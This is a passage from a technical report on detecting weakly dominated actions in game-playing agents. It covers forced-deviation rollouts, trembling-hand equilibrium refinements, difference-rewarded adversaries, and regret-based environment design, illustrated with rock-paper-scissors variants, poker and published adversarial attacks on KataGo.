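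- **Later moves.** Dominance assumes good play after the better action. In the chess example, White has to follow up with king to d7, and an agent that misses this move would draw anyway, hiding the loss. To measure the dominance gap, the tester should follow the dominating plan to the end. Letting the agent finish the game itself measures something else, namely how much this agent would gain by changing one action.

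If the proof of dominance is right and the rollouts follow the dominating plan, the average difference can't be negative for any forced move. Single rollouts may be negative, as when the top card really is the ace of spades, but a clearly negative average means there is an error in the proof or the code.

Forcing one move at a time can miss a flaw that appears only after two unusual moves. An opponent who makes ten decisions with three options each has 20 ways to deviate once and 180 ways to deviate twice, so forcing every combination soon becomes impractical.

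### Trembles

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a more systematic approach in 1975. He imagined that players' hands sometimes tremble, so that every available action has at least some small probability ε. As Farina explains in his lecture notes, the theorist finds an equilibrium of the game with these trembles, then shrinks ε towards zero. The strategies that remain in the limit are still an equilibrium of the original game. Because trembles can lead to every part of the game, players can't ignore the parts they would otherwise never reach.

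In a test, the opponent can follow its normal policy but play every other legal action with a small probability. All combinations of deviations then occur eventually, though some are very rare. If each deviation has a probability of 1%, a state that requires three comes up about once in a million games. The tester can instead force the path to that state, then multiply the measured loss by the path's probability.

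Trembles are useful because a best response to a fully mixed opponent, one who gives every pure strategy some probability, is never weakly dominated. The proof takes one line. Suppose t is a fully mixed opponent strategy and s′ weakly dominates s. Then

u₁(s′, t) − u₁(s, t) = Σⱼ t(j) × [u₁(s′, j) − u₁(s, j)] > 0,

because no term in the sum is negative and at least one is positive. So s earns less than s′ against t and can't be a best response.

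However, an agent that fails to best-respond to one particular mixture may still be undominated. In RPSQ, which adds a fourth move Q to rock, paper, scissors, always playing Paper earns 1/4 per game against an opponent who plays all four columns equally often, while the RPS agent earns 1/12 and the PSQ agent earns 0. The RPS agent is still undominated and has zero exploitability, whereas an agent that always plays Paper loses every game against Scissors.

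In a two-player game, every undominated strategy is a best response to at least one full mixture. For the RPS agent, one such mixture plays R 31⅓% of the time, P 32⅓%, S 33⅓% and Q 3%. Against this opponent, R, P and S each earn 0.01 per game and Q loses 0.02. To prove dominance with trembles alone, a tester would have to show that the action is not a best response to any full mixture. It is easier to find a comparator with the linear program for dominance, then use the trembling opponent to measure the loss relative to it.

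### Computing an undominated equilibrium

For some tests, the tester wants a reference player that is both unexploitable and undominated. Čermák and colleagues compute one with two linear programs. For a payoff matrix, the first program finds the value of the game:

maximise v subject to Σᵣ p(r) u₁(r, j) ≥ v for every j.

The second keeps v fixed and looks for the strategy that earns the most against a fully mixed opponent m, usually a uniformly random one:

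maximise Σⱼ m(j) Σᵣ p(r) u₁(r, j) subject to Σᵣ p(r) u₁(r, j) ≥ v for every j.

In both programs, the probabilities p(r) must be non-negative and sum to 1. The constraints in the second program allow only strategies with zero exploitability. Any strategy that weakly dominated the solution would also satisfy the constraints and earn more against m, so no such strategy exists.

In RPSQ, a strategy with zero exploitability earns (1/3 − q)/4 against a uniformly random opponent, where q is the probability that the strategy plays Q. The second program therefore sets q to zero and returns the RPS agent.

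For game trees, Čermák and colleagues write both programs in the sequence form. Rounding errors can make the computed v slightly too high, leaving the second program with no solution. Lowering v by a tiny amount fixes this.

Doing worse than the reference player in one comparison doesn't prove that an agent plays dominated actions. The reference player doesn't necessarily dominate the agent, because two undominated equilibrium strategies may each do better against different opponents.

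An undominated equilibrium can still include foolish play that depends on an unlikely gift from the opponent, as in the version of Guess-the-Ace where player 1 may pay even for a wrong guess. The uniform opponent avoids this problem because it pays half the time after either wrong guess, so the sensible guess earns about $990 per offer and the silly guess, the ace of spades, earns about $510. But the program would choose the silly guess against a mixture that almost always rewards a wrong guess of the ace of spades and almost never rewards the other wrong guess. Testers who use this program should therefore report which mixture m they used.

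### Who should tremble

Extensive-form perfect equilibrium and quasi-perfect equilibrium are standard refinements of Nash equilibrium that use trembles, or small chances of a mistake. Players guard against their opponent's future mistakes in both, but guard against their own only in an extensive-form perfect equilibrium. Farina, Gatti and Sandholm point out in *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games* (2018) that an extensive-form perfect equilibrium can include weakly dominated strategies, while a quasi-perfect equilibrium never does.

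In a constructed example, the agent can end the game and take 1 point, or play on. If it plays on, it must choose between a good move, which keeps the point, and a blunder, which loses 3 points. The opponent then moves, and a mistake gives the agent 1 extra point. If both players tremble with probability ε, playing on earns about 1 + ε − 3ε, which is less than 1, so a player who expects to tremble should take the point. But ending the game is weakly dominated, because a player who can trust itself to make the good move never does worse by playing on and does better when the opponent makes a mistake.

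In a dominance test, only the opponent should deviate at random. Some training methods make the agent act randomly part of the time, and an agent trained this way may have learned to take the safe point because of its own random moves. The tester should turn this randomness off during the test, though the agent may still take the safe point as it learned to in training.

Farina and Sandholm, in *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines* (2021), define one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which the opponent trembles and the machine never does. They also give an example in which trembles cause a problem. Player 1 first chooses a or b. Choosing a ends the game with 2 points for player 1. After b, player 2 chooses r or s. After r, player 1 chooses c, worth 1 point, or d, worth −2 points. After s, player 1 chooses p or q, both worth 0 points.

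Suppose a programmer requires each of player 1's sequences of moves, including b then c, b then d, b then p, and b then q, to have probability at least ε. Everything after b pays less than a, so player 1 plays b with the lowest probability allowed, which is 2ε. After r, player 1 must then split that 2ε equally between c and d, however small ε is, even though d pays 3 points less than c. Player 1's average payoff is −1/2 after r and 0 after s, so player 2 plays r almost always.

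As ε shrinks to zero, both players' plans after b remain irrational. Player 1 still plays d half the time, and player 2 still plays r, although s would be better against a player 1 who always chose c. (Farina and Sandholm give the probability of b as 4ε, but the requirements for the moves after r and after s overlap, so 2ε is enough. Their conclusion doesn't change.)

This mistake is easy to make because the variables in a sequence-form program are the probabilities of whole sequences. The usual remedy for quasi-perfect equilibrium is to require a probability of at least ε for one-move sequences, ε² for two-move sequences and so on. In the example, player 1 then plays b with probability ε and, after r, chooses d with probability ε. The simplest way to simulate a trembling opponent is to add the noise separately at each decision.

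### Choosing the opponent's mistakes

Uniform trembles are the simplest choice and guarantee that every legal move occurs. But they make a blunder as likely as a slight inaccuracy, so the results may be a poor guide to how an agent will perform against the opponents it actually meets.

A cost-sensitive model makes expensive mistakes rarer. Čermák and colleagues use a standard model of human error called quantal response equilibrium. If u(a) is the expected payoff of action a, the player chooses it with probability

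e^(λu(a)) / Σₐ′ e^(λu(a′)).

When λ is zero, the player chooses uniformly at random. As λ grows, the player makes fewer mistakes that lower its payoff. In the test, the opponent may therefore almost never play an exposing move that greatly lowers its own payoff.

Cost-sensitive opponents can also make a flawed agent look better than a sensible one if they adjust to the agent. In a constructed version of Guess-the-Ace, player 1 knows how the agent will guess and chooses by this formula, with λ = 0.005 per dollar. Against the sensible agent, an offer costs player 1 about $981, so player 1 makes one in only 0.7% of games. Against the silly agent, an offer costs about $19, so player 1 makes one in 48% of games. As a result, the sensible agent earns about $7.20 per game and the silly one about $9.20.

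The comparison fails because the two agents faced different opponents. Weak dominance guarantees that the better strategy does at least as well when both strategies face the same opponent strategy. A tester should therefore generate an opponent once, freeze it, and run both the agent and its comparator against it.

Earlier checkpoints, copies of an agent saved during training, are another source of imperfect opponents. They take little extra work to obtain, and their mistakes are ones a learning program really makes. However, if the agent trained by playing against itself, it has already met these opponents, and they exposed any dominated action it still plays too rarely for training to remove it. Checkpoints from other training runs or from very early in training are more likely to reveal something new. If the agent will play against people, records of human games better show which mistakes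 are common, but they may still lack the rare moves that expose a dominated action.

Davis, Burch and Bowling (2014), in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength*, suggest using opponents of graded strength. A response function takes the agent's strategy and returns an opponent strategy. The weakest kind always returns the same fixed opponent, and the strongest returns a best response. For strengths in between, they use UCT, a search method that learns to exploit a strategy from sample games and gets stronger as it sees more of them.

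Their reason is that exploitability measures how bad the worst case is, not how hard it is for an opponent to find. They cite an experiment in Leduc poker that ranked a pool of strategies by their results against each other. The correlation between exploitability and rank was only 0.15 when the ranking used average winnings, and 0.30 when it repeatedly eliminated the worst performer. At the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the winner of the limit hold'em event under the elimination ranking was more exploitable than three of the programs it beat.

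These results support testing against several kinds of opponent, but they aren't specifically about dominance. A response function also produces a different opponent for each agent, so the same precaution applies. An opponent that learns to beat the agent may also avoid the move that would expose a weakly dominated action, which is a matter for adversarial training.

Even when mistakes are equally rare, their details can decide which strategy looks better. In *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2022) analyses a small poker game in which player 1 is equally likely to get a winning or losing hand and may bet 0, 1 or 2. The pot starts at 1, and player 2 may call or fold. In equilibrium, player 1 never bets 1, so player 2 can call that bet with any probability from 1/2 to 2/3.

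If mistaken bets of 1 come equally often from winning and losing hands, calling earns 1/2 more than folding, so calling two thirds of the time does better than calling half the time. If they come only from winning hands, calling loses 1 more than folding, so calling half the time does better. Neither calling rate therefore dominates the other. A tester who tried only the first kind of mistake would find that an agent calling half the time earns 1/12 less per bet, and might wrongly report its strategy as dominated.

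Under the standard refinements, player 2 calls with probability 2/3. Ganzfried instead proposes that player 2 assume player 1 plays as rationally as possible apart from the mistake just observed, which gives a calling probability of 5/9. At that probability, player 1 gets exactly 1/9 less from betting 1 than from its best alternative, whichever hand it holds.

### What the experiments found

In each of their games, Čermák and colleagues compared an ordinary equilibrium strategy from a linear program with strategies from an undominated equilibrium, a quasi-perfect equilibrium and a normal-form proper equilibrium, which assumes that players make worse mistakes less often. For each imperfect opponent, they also computed the best and worst equilibrium strategies by maximising or minimising the objective in the second program above, with that opponent in place of m. These two strategies give a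 scale for judging how well any equilibrium strategy does against that opponent.

Some of the opponents came from stopping the poker algorithm CFR early, and others from Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves by simulating many games. A third group followed the quantal response model with different values of λ. The tests used six-card Leduc poker, four-card Goofspiel averaged over ten card orders, and ten random games with three moves per player and three choices at each move.

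All the refined strategies did better than the ordinary equilibrium in poker and, by smaller margins, in the random games. They differed little from one another. In poker, the largest difference between any two refinements was 0.00006 chips per game against CFR, 0.008 against tree search and 0.03 against the quantal response opponents.

The undominated equilibrium did best against nearly random quantal response opponents, which is unsurprising because Čermák and colleagues had optimised it against a uniformly random opponent. As the opponents became more rational, it fell behind the other two refinements. Against the tree search opponent in Goofspiel, all the refinements were somewhat further from the best equilibrium, because that opponent chose the right strategies but mixed them in the wrong proportions. Further runs on five-card Goofspiel and on Leduc poker with two bet sizes gave consistent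 results.

Relative differences can exaggerate the practical effect. Against CFR opponents in poker, the payoffs of all the equilibrium strategies varied by only a few thousandths of a chip per game. The gap between the best and worst equilibria also measures dominated play only indirectly, because two undominated strategies can earn different payoffs against the same opponent.

The 2018 paper by Farina and colleagues is sometimes relevant to which equilibria a tester has time to compute, but its experiments measured only running time. Earlier methods set ε small enough to guarantee the right answer, which in five-rank Leduc poker meant about 10⁻⁵⁸⁸³. The new method starts with a much larger ε, checks whether the solution would still be optimal as ε approaches zero, and halves ε if it wouldn't. In nine-rank Leduc poker, it found a quasi-perfect equilibrium in about 52 seconds, compared with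 about five seconds for an ordinary equilibrium. The older methods hadn't finished after six hours.

Farina and Sandholm tested how well refined strategies play against imperfect opponents. They ran CFR for 10,000 iterations and used its intermediate strategies as the opponents. Against each one, they compared a one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium strategy with two ordinary equilibrium strategies from the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX. The games were three sizes of Leduc poker, four-card Goofspiel, liar's dice and an endgame from the match in which the program Libratus beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em.

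The refined strategy usually earned more. Its advantage was at most about 1% of the game value in Goofspiel, but was on the order of 100% in the largest Leduc game and several hundred percent for one player in the Libratus endgame. These percentages depend partly on the choice of scale, since dividing by a small game value makes any difference look large. The opponents were also much weaker in some games than in others, with exploitability reaching about ten times the game value in Leduc poker but only about a fifth of it in Goofspiel.

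In liar's dice, an ordinary equilibrium sometimes earned more than the refined strategy against opponents whose exploitability was up to about three times the value of the game. In the Libratus endgame, the CPLEX strategies weren't accurate equilibria, probably because of numerical errors, so the Gurobi comparison is more reliable.

Even the endgame was simplified, with fewer bet sizes than Libratus used. It still had about 21.6 million possible endings, and computing the refined strategy took about 20 minutes for one player and 10 for the other. Farina and Sandholm call the comparison a "first smoke test" and say it doesn't prove a significant advantage against people.

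### Does weak dominance matter in large games?

Ganzfried's 2019 view that weak dominance hardly matters in large realistic games rested partly on random payoff matrices. A strategy can be weakly but not strictly dominated only if some payoffs tie exactly, which essentially never happens in random matrices. He added that even a tiny amount of noise in the payoffs of other games would also eliminate ties.

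This argument works for matrices whose entries all vary independently, but not for many game trees. In Guess-the-Ace, player 2's two guesses tie when player 1 quits because the game ends the same way for both. Adding noise to the final payoffs doesn't break this tie. Large games have many parts that an opponent can choose never to enter, so such ties should be common.

Ganzfried also found that very few actions are dominated in Kuhn poker with a large deck, but he used the strict 2019 definition that he later replaced. Farina and colleagues do agree that only a few strategies in poker are dominated, because a bad action can often turn out well if the opponent later makes a mistake. They think avoiding dominated strategies helps but doesn't stop a player from relying on unlikely mistakes by the opponent, so they recommend quasi-perfect or extensive-form perfect equilibria instead. They also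 dispute that undominated equilibria are generally as good as quasi-perfect ones, noting that Čermák and colleagues' poker results came from small artificial games and two models of mistakes.

Ganzfried's own earlier work provides some evidence on the other side. Čermák and colleagues cite an experiment by Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm in which a complex poker program played better when it solved endgames for an undominated equilibrium instead of an ordinary one. So refinement can help a full poker program, although the experiment doesn't show how many weakly dominated actions the ordinary version played.

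The strongest support for Ganzfried's view comes from Čermák and colleagues' random games without observations, where the choice of equilibrium made no difference. A likely reason is that each payoff was the sum of values for the individual moves. If a player's choices never affect the other player's values or options, each player has a best plan, and a refinement has nothing to choose between.

The experiments suggest that choosing a better equilibrium matters most against weak opponents and in games where players respond to what they see, and much less against opponents close to equilibrium. These experiments compared computed equilibrium strategies rather than trained neural networks, which may have other weaknesses that lose more. For a particular network, forced-deviation rollouts measure the loss more directly than a count of dominated actions in the whole game, because even one dominated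 action can cause a large loss if the agent's actual opponents often expose it.

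## Training an adversary to find dominated play

Forced deviations work when the tester knows which opponent moves to try. In a large game there may be too many candidates, and random trembles may take too long to reach the relevant one. The tester can instead train an adversary, a second program that learns which opponent strategy exposes the flaw, but this works only if the adversary has the right reward.

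### Why rewarding wins doesn't work

Testers usually reward an adversary for winning, as they do when estimating exploitability, so it misses the same flaws.

The PSQ agent in RPSQ plays the dominated move Q a third of the time, but all four adversary moves earn an average of 0 against it. Many learning methods raise the probability of moves that earn more than average, and here no move does. The adversary's strategy therefore drifts with sampling noise, and its average reward stays at 0 whether or not it plays the move that exposes Q.

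In Guess-the-Ace, the reward trains the adversary not to make the offers that would expose the flaw. An offer costs the adversary about $19 on average if the agent guesses the ace of spades and about $981 if the agent guesses sensibly, so the adversary learns to end the game in both cases. The flawed agent and the sensible one therefore both score zero, and more training only makes the offers that would tell them apart rarer.

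### What such adversaries find in Go

Adversaries trained to win are good at finding mistakes that lose games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They froze KataGo and trained an adversary on the moves the adversary made in games against KataGo. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, so training started against early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

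One adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Wang and colleagues blocked that mistake and trained again, and the new adversary found a different weakness, in how KataGo judges certain large groups of stones. This second adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

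These mistakes turn won games into losses, so an adversary rewarded for winning learns to find them. They also raise exploitability, unlike the weakly dominated actions that this report is about.

One bad result doesn't prove that a strategy is dominated. Amateur players beat the adversaries that KataGo loses to, but KataGo does far better than amateurs against strong players, so the amateurs' strategies don't dominate KataGo's.

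### Rewarding the difference

Weak dominance compares two strategies against the same opponent, so the adversary's reward should too. Let s be the agent's strategy and c the comparator. The adversary's reward for playing an opponent strategy t is

D(t) = u₁(c, t) − u₁(s, t).

When the comparator in RPSQ is the RPS agent, the adversary earns 1/3 by playing column Q and 0 by playing any other column. An adversary that starts by playing all four columns equally often averages 1/12. Playing column Q earns it 1/4 more than that average, so training raises column Q's probability from the first step.

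If the comparator in Guess-the-Ace guesses that the top card is some other card, an offer earns the adversary about $981 − $19 = $962, while ending the game earns nothing. Offering, which the adversary previously learned to avoid, is now its best move.

A simple implementation, again as a proposal, is to toss a coin before each training game to decide whether the adversary plays against the comparator or the agent. The adversary receives 2u₁ in games against the comparator and −2u₁ in games against the agent, so its expected reward is D(t). Standard reinforcement-learning software can handle this because it is an ordinary one-player learning problem with one hidden fact, the result of the toss. In small games, the backward calculation that finds a best response can also maximise D exactly, because the coin toss is one more chance event.

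The adversary may infer the result of the toss from moves it would normally see, but it must have no other information about the toss and no memory of earlier games. Otherwise it could help the comparator and hurt the agent. For example, if the comparator and the agent both always played Rock, an adversary that knew which one it was facing could play Scissors against the comparator and Paper against the agent, and get a reward of 2 even though the two play identically.

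This reward often makes the adversary act against its own interests in the game, as when it makes an offer that costs it $19. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) calls this self-sabotage and treats it as a problem in cooperative games, where an adversary rewarded for its partner's failure can ruin the result whatever the partner does. Allowing only rational adversaries would be a mistake here, because it would rule out the offer in Guess-the-Ace. The difference reward already removes the incentive for pointless sabotage, because the adversary earns nothing if the comparator would have done just as badly.

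### Why the comparator has to come first

It is tempting to skip choosing a comparator and measure the agent against the best response to each opponent. This gives the agent's regret,

regret(t) = maxᵣ u₁(r, t) − u₁(s, t),

where r runs over the agent's pure strategies. The regrets in RPSQ are:

| | against R | against P | against S | against Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPS agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
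| PSQ agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The RPS agent has a regret of 1 against pure Rock, because Paper would have won every game. Yet no strategy dominates the RPS agent. Paper does better against Rock but worse against Scissors. An adversary rewarded for regret would therefore wrongly flag the RPS agent. Its highest possible reward against the PSQ agent is also 1, so the reward doesn't distinguish the two agents.

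An action is weakly dominated only if the same alternative does at least as well against every opponent, whereas regret can be measured against a different alternative for each opponent. The tester therefore has to choose the alternative before the adversary chooses its strategy.

Regret gives the right answer in Guess-the-Ace, where guessing that the card is not the ace of spades is the best plan whatever player 1 does. If player 1 makes the offer, guessing the ace has a regret of $962, while guessing against it has none. Few games of interest have one plan that is best whatever the opponent does.

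### A procedure with two adversaries

The definition of weak dominance has two parts, so a tester could train one adversary for each. The design below is a proposal, not a published protocol.

1. Choose a comparator, then freeze it and the agent.
2. Train a flaw seeker, an adversary with reward u₁(c, t) − u₁(s, t). It looks for opponent strategies against which the comparator does better.
3. Train a counterexample seeker, with the opposite reward, u₁(s, t) − u₁(c, t). It looks for opponent strategies against which the agent does better.
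4. Freeze both adversaries and measure their rewards again in new games.

The tester should claim dominance only if the flaw seeker succeeds and the counterexample seeker fails:

| Flaw seeker's reward | Counterexample seeker's reward | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| positive | not above zero | evidence that the comparator weakly dominates the agent |
| positive | positive | neither dominates the other |
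| not above zero | positive | evidence that the agent weakly dominates the comparator |
| not above zero | not above zero | no difference found |

With the PSQ agent and the RPS comparator, the flaw seeker earns 1/3 by playing column Q, and the counterexample seeker can't earn more than 0. In Guess-the-Ace, the flaw seeker earns $962 by making offers. The counterexample seeker would lose $962 by making an offer, so it ends the game instead and earns nothing. The test correctly reports both agents as dominated.

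The procedure also prevents the false alarm about the RPS agent. If the comparator always plays Paper, the flaw seeker earns 1 against pure Rock, but the counterexample seeker also earns 1 by playing Scissors, so neither strategy dominates the other.

A badly chosen comparator can hide a real flaw, so the tester may need several attempts. Here is how the search could go for the PSQ agent, which earns 0 in every column:

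- The tester starts with Paper, which earns the most against a uniformly random opponent. The counterexample seeker plays column S, where Paper loses 1.
- The tester looks for the strategy that earns the most against the random opponent while at least breaking even in column S. This is half Paper and half Rock. The counterexample seeker plays column P, where the new comparator loses 1/2.
- The best strategy that at least breaks even in both columns is the RPS agent. The counterexample seeker now finds nothing, and the flaw seeker finds column Q.

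Using old counterexamples to improve the comparator is legitimate, provided that the tester trains both adversaries again after freezing the new one.

In a large game, the natural comparison is with a copy of the agent that replaces the suspect action with a better plan and otherwise plays identically. A separately trained agent is usually a poor choice, because two strong networks differ in many decisions and each will probably do better than the other against some opponent.

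### What a failed search is worth

If the flaw seeker succeeds, it produces an opponent, and anyone can check the loss by playing more games against it. But the claim of dominance depends on the counterexample seeker failing, and it may fail either because no counterexample exists or because the search was too weak. A poorly trained counterexample seeker can therefore lead the tester to report a flaw that isn't there.

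This could happen in the version of Guess-the-Ace where player 1 may pay even for a wrong guess, which makes the silly guess undominated. The counterexample seeker could earn $19 per offer by always paying after a wrong guess of the ace of spades and never after the other wrong guess. But if it starts by paying half the time in both cases, each offer costs it about $481. Offers become profitable only when it pays for more than 98% of wrong ace guesses, even if it never pays for the other wrong guess. A seeker that stops making offers before learning this would end with a reward of zero, and the tester would wrongly report dominance.

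Work on defending Go programs shows that a failed attack can wrongly suggest a program is robust. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. Extra training on positions from known attacks produced a version of KataGo that never lost to the original adversary. But after more training, an adversary won 65% of its games against a December 2023 version that examined 4,096 positions per move. A program with a different network architecture lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary, even when it examined 65,536 positions per move.

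For the remaining defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the adversary and training the Go program for nine rounds. In three of the later rounds, the adversary did poorly against the program it was attacking, which could have been mistaken for robustness. But the last adversary beat all the earlier versions of the program, so they concluded that the three weak adversaries had probably got stuck during training. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences.

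The size of the program's search also limits what an adversary's failure shows. Another adversary won 81% of games against the final program when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. A tester who had tried only the larger search might have missed the weakness.

With the same number of games per pairing, the two-adversary procedure needs four times as many games as an ordinary attack, because each adversary has to play both the comparator and the agent. The comparator needs no further training, however. Methods that measure regret directly can need much more computation. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one called FARR, which trains a new policy to find the best possible result in every environment it evaluates.

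Several precautions make a failed search more informative:

- **Repeat the search from different starting points.** If ten independent runs all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that a single run has less than a 26% chance of finding a counterexample. This measures the search method, and a counterexample that the method can't find would still go unnoticed.
- **Plant a counterexample.** The tester makes a copy of the comparator with a known mistake in one rare situation, then checks whether the counterexample seeker finds it with the same training budget. If it doesn't, its failure against the real comparator means little.
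- **Keep many candidates.** *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which trains agents on hard environments to stop them learning the wrong goal, keeps a collection of the environments with the highest estimated regret and makes random edits to them. A tester could do the same with opponent strategies, to avoid relying on one adversary's path through training.
- **Retest successes too.** If twenty adversaries have no real advantage, a test at the 5% level will on average still flag one of them. New games for the best candidate usually settle the matter.

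### Regret in environment design

The closest large body of research concerns the environments agents train in rather than their opponents. In unsupervised environment design, an adversary chooses features of the environment, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and the agent learns in the resulting environments, which researchers call levels.

An adversary rewarded for the agent's failures tends to build mazes with no route to the goal. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) fixes this by training a second agent, the antagonist, in the same mazes. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's score minus the first agent's score, so it gets no reward for an impossible maze. Agents trained this way did better in unfamiliar environments than agents trained in random or worst-case ones.

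The antagonist keeps learning, though, so it isn't a fixed comparator. In RPSQ, it could learn Paper whenever the adversary favoured Rock, which would bring back the false alarm. Dennis and colleagues also compare the antagonist's best attempt with the first agent's average, because this gives the adversary a less noisy signal. A dominance test shouldn't do this, because it would make one of two identical players look much better than the other. If each wins or loses one point on a fair coin toss, the best of four attempts averages 7/8 of a point, while the average attempt scores zero.

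In theory, this kind of training leads to a minimax-regret policy, which minimizes the agent's worst-case regret. Dennis and colleagues prove that such a policy succeeds wherever success is possible, if success is clearly better than failure and some single policy can succeed on every solvable level. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still relies on a similar guarantee. But the guarantee doesn't help in RPSQ, because no strategy there does best against every opponent.

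The PSQ agent is a minimax-regret policy. The best payoff in each column of RPSQ is 1, so regret is 1 minus the agent's payoff, and minimising worst-case regret is the same as minimising exploitability. The RPS agent and the PSQ agent both achieve the minimum worst-case regret of 1.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) found the same kind of indifference in trained agents. In one experiment, the agent chooses among 64 levers, gaining a point for the correct one and losing a point for any other. The adversary decides whether to show the agent which lever is correct. Hiding the answer multiplies the payoff by ten.

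The agent's average regret is about 19.7 points when the answer is hidden and it can only guess, compared with only about 2 points when it guesses at random with the answer visible. An adversary that maximises regret therefore keeps hiding the answer, although the agent has nothing left to learn when it is hidden. The agents in the experiment rarely saw the answer during training, and played almost at random even when they could see it. They still met the worst-case regret bound, which left plenty of room for this mistake, much as slack leaves room for dominated play.

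Beukman and colleagues' refinement trains the agent in stages. Once the agent reaches minimax regret, they freeze its behaviour in every situation that can occur on the levels the adversary used, then train it on the remaining levels. They prove that no stage raises the worst-case regret, either overall or on the levels not yet used. In the lever game, an agent trained with their practical version chose correctly whenever the answer was visible.

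The method also helped simulated robots learn to walk. A four-legged robot scored 257 on average, compared with −50 after ordinary regret-based training, and three other body types improved too. Beukman and colleagues deliberately included levels with regret that the agent couldn't reduce, and they note that such levels weren't a major problem in many earlier benchmarks.

This refinement would still accept the PSQ agent. In RPSQ, the agent chooses its move without seeing the opponent's, so the first stage freezes its whole strategy. The refinement can help only when the agent can distinguish the remaining levels from those it has already trained on.

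A stricter rule, which Beukman and colleagues leave for future work, would solve this by breaking ties on the second-highest regret, then the third-highest, and so on. In RPSQ, the rule selects the RPS agent because its lowest regret is 2/3, while the PSQ agent's is 1. The rule works in general if it covers all the opponent's pure strategies. A dominating strategy never has higher regret than the strategy it dominates, and has lower regret against at least one opponent, so a weakly dominated strategy can't rank first. Listing all the pure strategies is practical only in small games.

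Recent methods often estimate regret without a comparator, because nobody knows the best policy for a complex environment. *TRACED* (2025) describes two common estimates. Positive value loss measures how far results exceed the agent's predictions, and maximum Monte Carlo uses the highest score the agent has achieved on the level. In every column of RPSQ, the PSQ agent's best score is 1 and its average is 0, so comparing the two gives 1 in every column and doesn't single out column Q.

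*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead chooses levels by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This usefully favours levels that the agent sometimes solves during training. But *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems* points out that the score is zero on levels where the agent always fails, even if they are solvable. A level where the agent always loses by choosing a dominated action would therefore get the same score as one where it always wins.

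### Published searches with a fixed comparator

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) comes closer to the flaw seeker. It tests TiZero, a trained agent for simulated football, by searching for game situations where other frozen policies do better. The search repeatedly changes a stored situation and compares how well a reference policy does against TiZero with how well TiZero does against a copy of itself. It keeps situations with a larger difference and spreads them over 160 categories so that they don't all show the same weakness. In about 70% of the situations it found, the reference policy quickly scored a goal against TiZero, although some reference policies were nominally weaker.

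This shows that TiZero plays some situations badly, but not that any reference policy dominates it. The search varies the situation and always uses TiZero as the opponent. It also has no counterexample seeker, which would probably find many situations where TiZero does better than a weaker reference policy.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), which describes the same method, explains that using several reference policies helps because each may be good in different situations. Together they give a lower bound on the agent's true regret. A dominance test would have to compare the agent with each reference policy separately, because taking the best one in each situation would make the comparator depend on the opponent again. For example, with Rock, Paper and Scissors as the reference policies in RPSQ, the RPS agent would again have a regret of 1.

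*Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) describes a similar method for comparing autonomous systems, called differential adaptive stress testing, which searches a simulator for scenarios where one agent fails and another doesn't. The search receives its usual reward when the chosen agent fails and the negative of that reward when the other agent fails. A tester could run it twice, swapping the agents for the second run, to get both halves of the two-adversary procedure. The tester would also need to base the reward on payoffs instead of failures, because two agents can fail equally often while one consistently earns less.

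## Auditing how often the agent chooses dominated actions

A tester can measure how often an agent chooses a dominated action by putting the agent in the test state and recording its moves. This works even if no opponent ever punishes the action. Forced deviations and trained adversaries instead measure how much the action loses. In RPSQ, the PSQ agent plays the dominated move Q a third of the time, so the chance that it never plays Q in 11 games is (2/3)¹¹ ≈ 0.012, or about 1%. Detecting the same flaw from win rates can take hundreds of thousands of games.

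### What to record at each test state

Many agents choose a move in several steps, and a dominated action can appear at one step and vanish at the next. The tester should therefore record:

- the probability that the network gives to each legal action
- the action that the agent plays after any search
- the settings that turn probabilities into a move
- the exposing move and the dominance gap

One common setting is the temperature T. The agent raises each action's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Lowering T shifts probability toward the most likely action. In the limit as T approaches zero, the agent always picks that action, which is called greedy play.

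*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) uses another rule for DeepNash, an agent that plays the board game Stratego. DeepNash drops every action with a probability below 3% and rescales the rest. It then rounds each probability up to a multiple of 1/16, starting with the most likely action, and stops when the total reaches 1.

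In a constructed example, the network gives the dominating action 70% and the dominated action 30%. The agent then plays the dominated action this often:

| How the agent picks its move | Dominated action |
|---|---|
| Sampling from the network's probabilities | 30% |
| Temperature 2 | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 16% |
| DeepNash's rule | 25% |
| Greedy play | 0% |

A tester who watched only greedy play would record a rate of zero, no matter how many games they watched. If the developer later switched to sampling to make the agent less predictable, it would again play the dominated action 30% of the time. Greedy play can also make a flaw worse. If the network gave the dominated action a probability of 51%, a greedy agent would play it every time.

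The rate of dominated actions after all these steps describes the agent that people will face, and the network's own probabilities show which of them could return if the settings change. For agents that estimate a payoff for each action instead of a probability, the tester should record those estimates and how often the agent acts at random.

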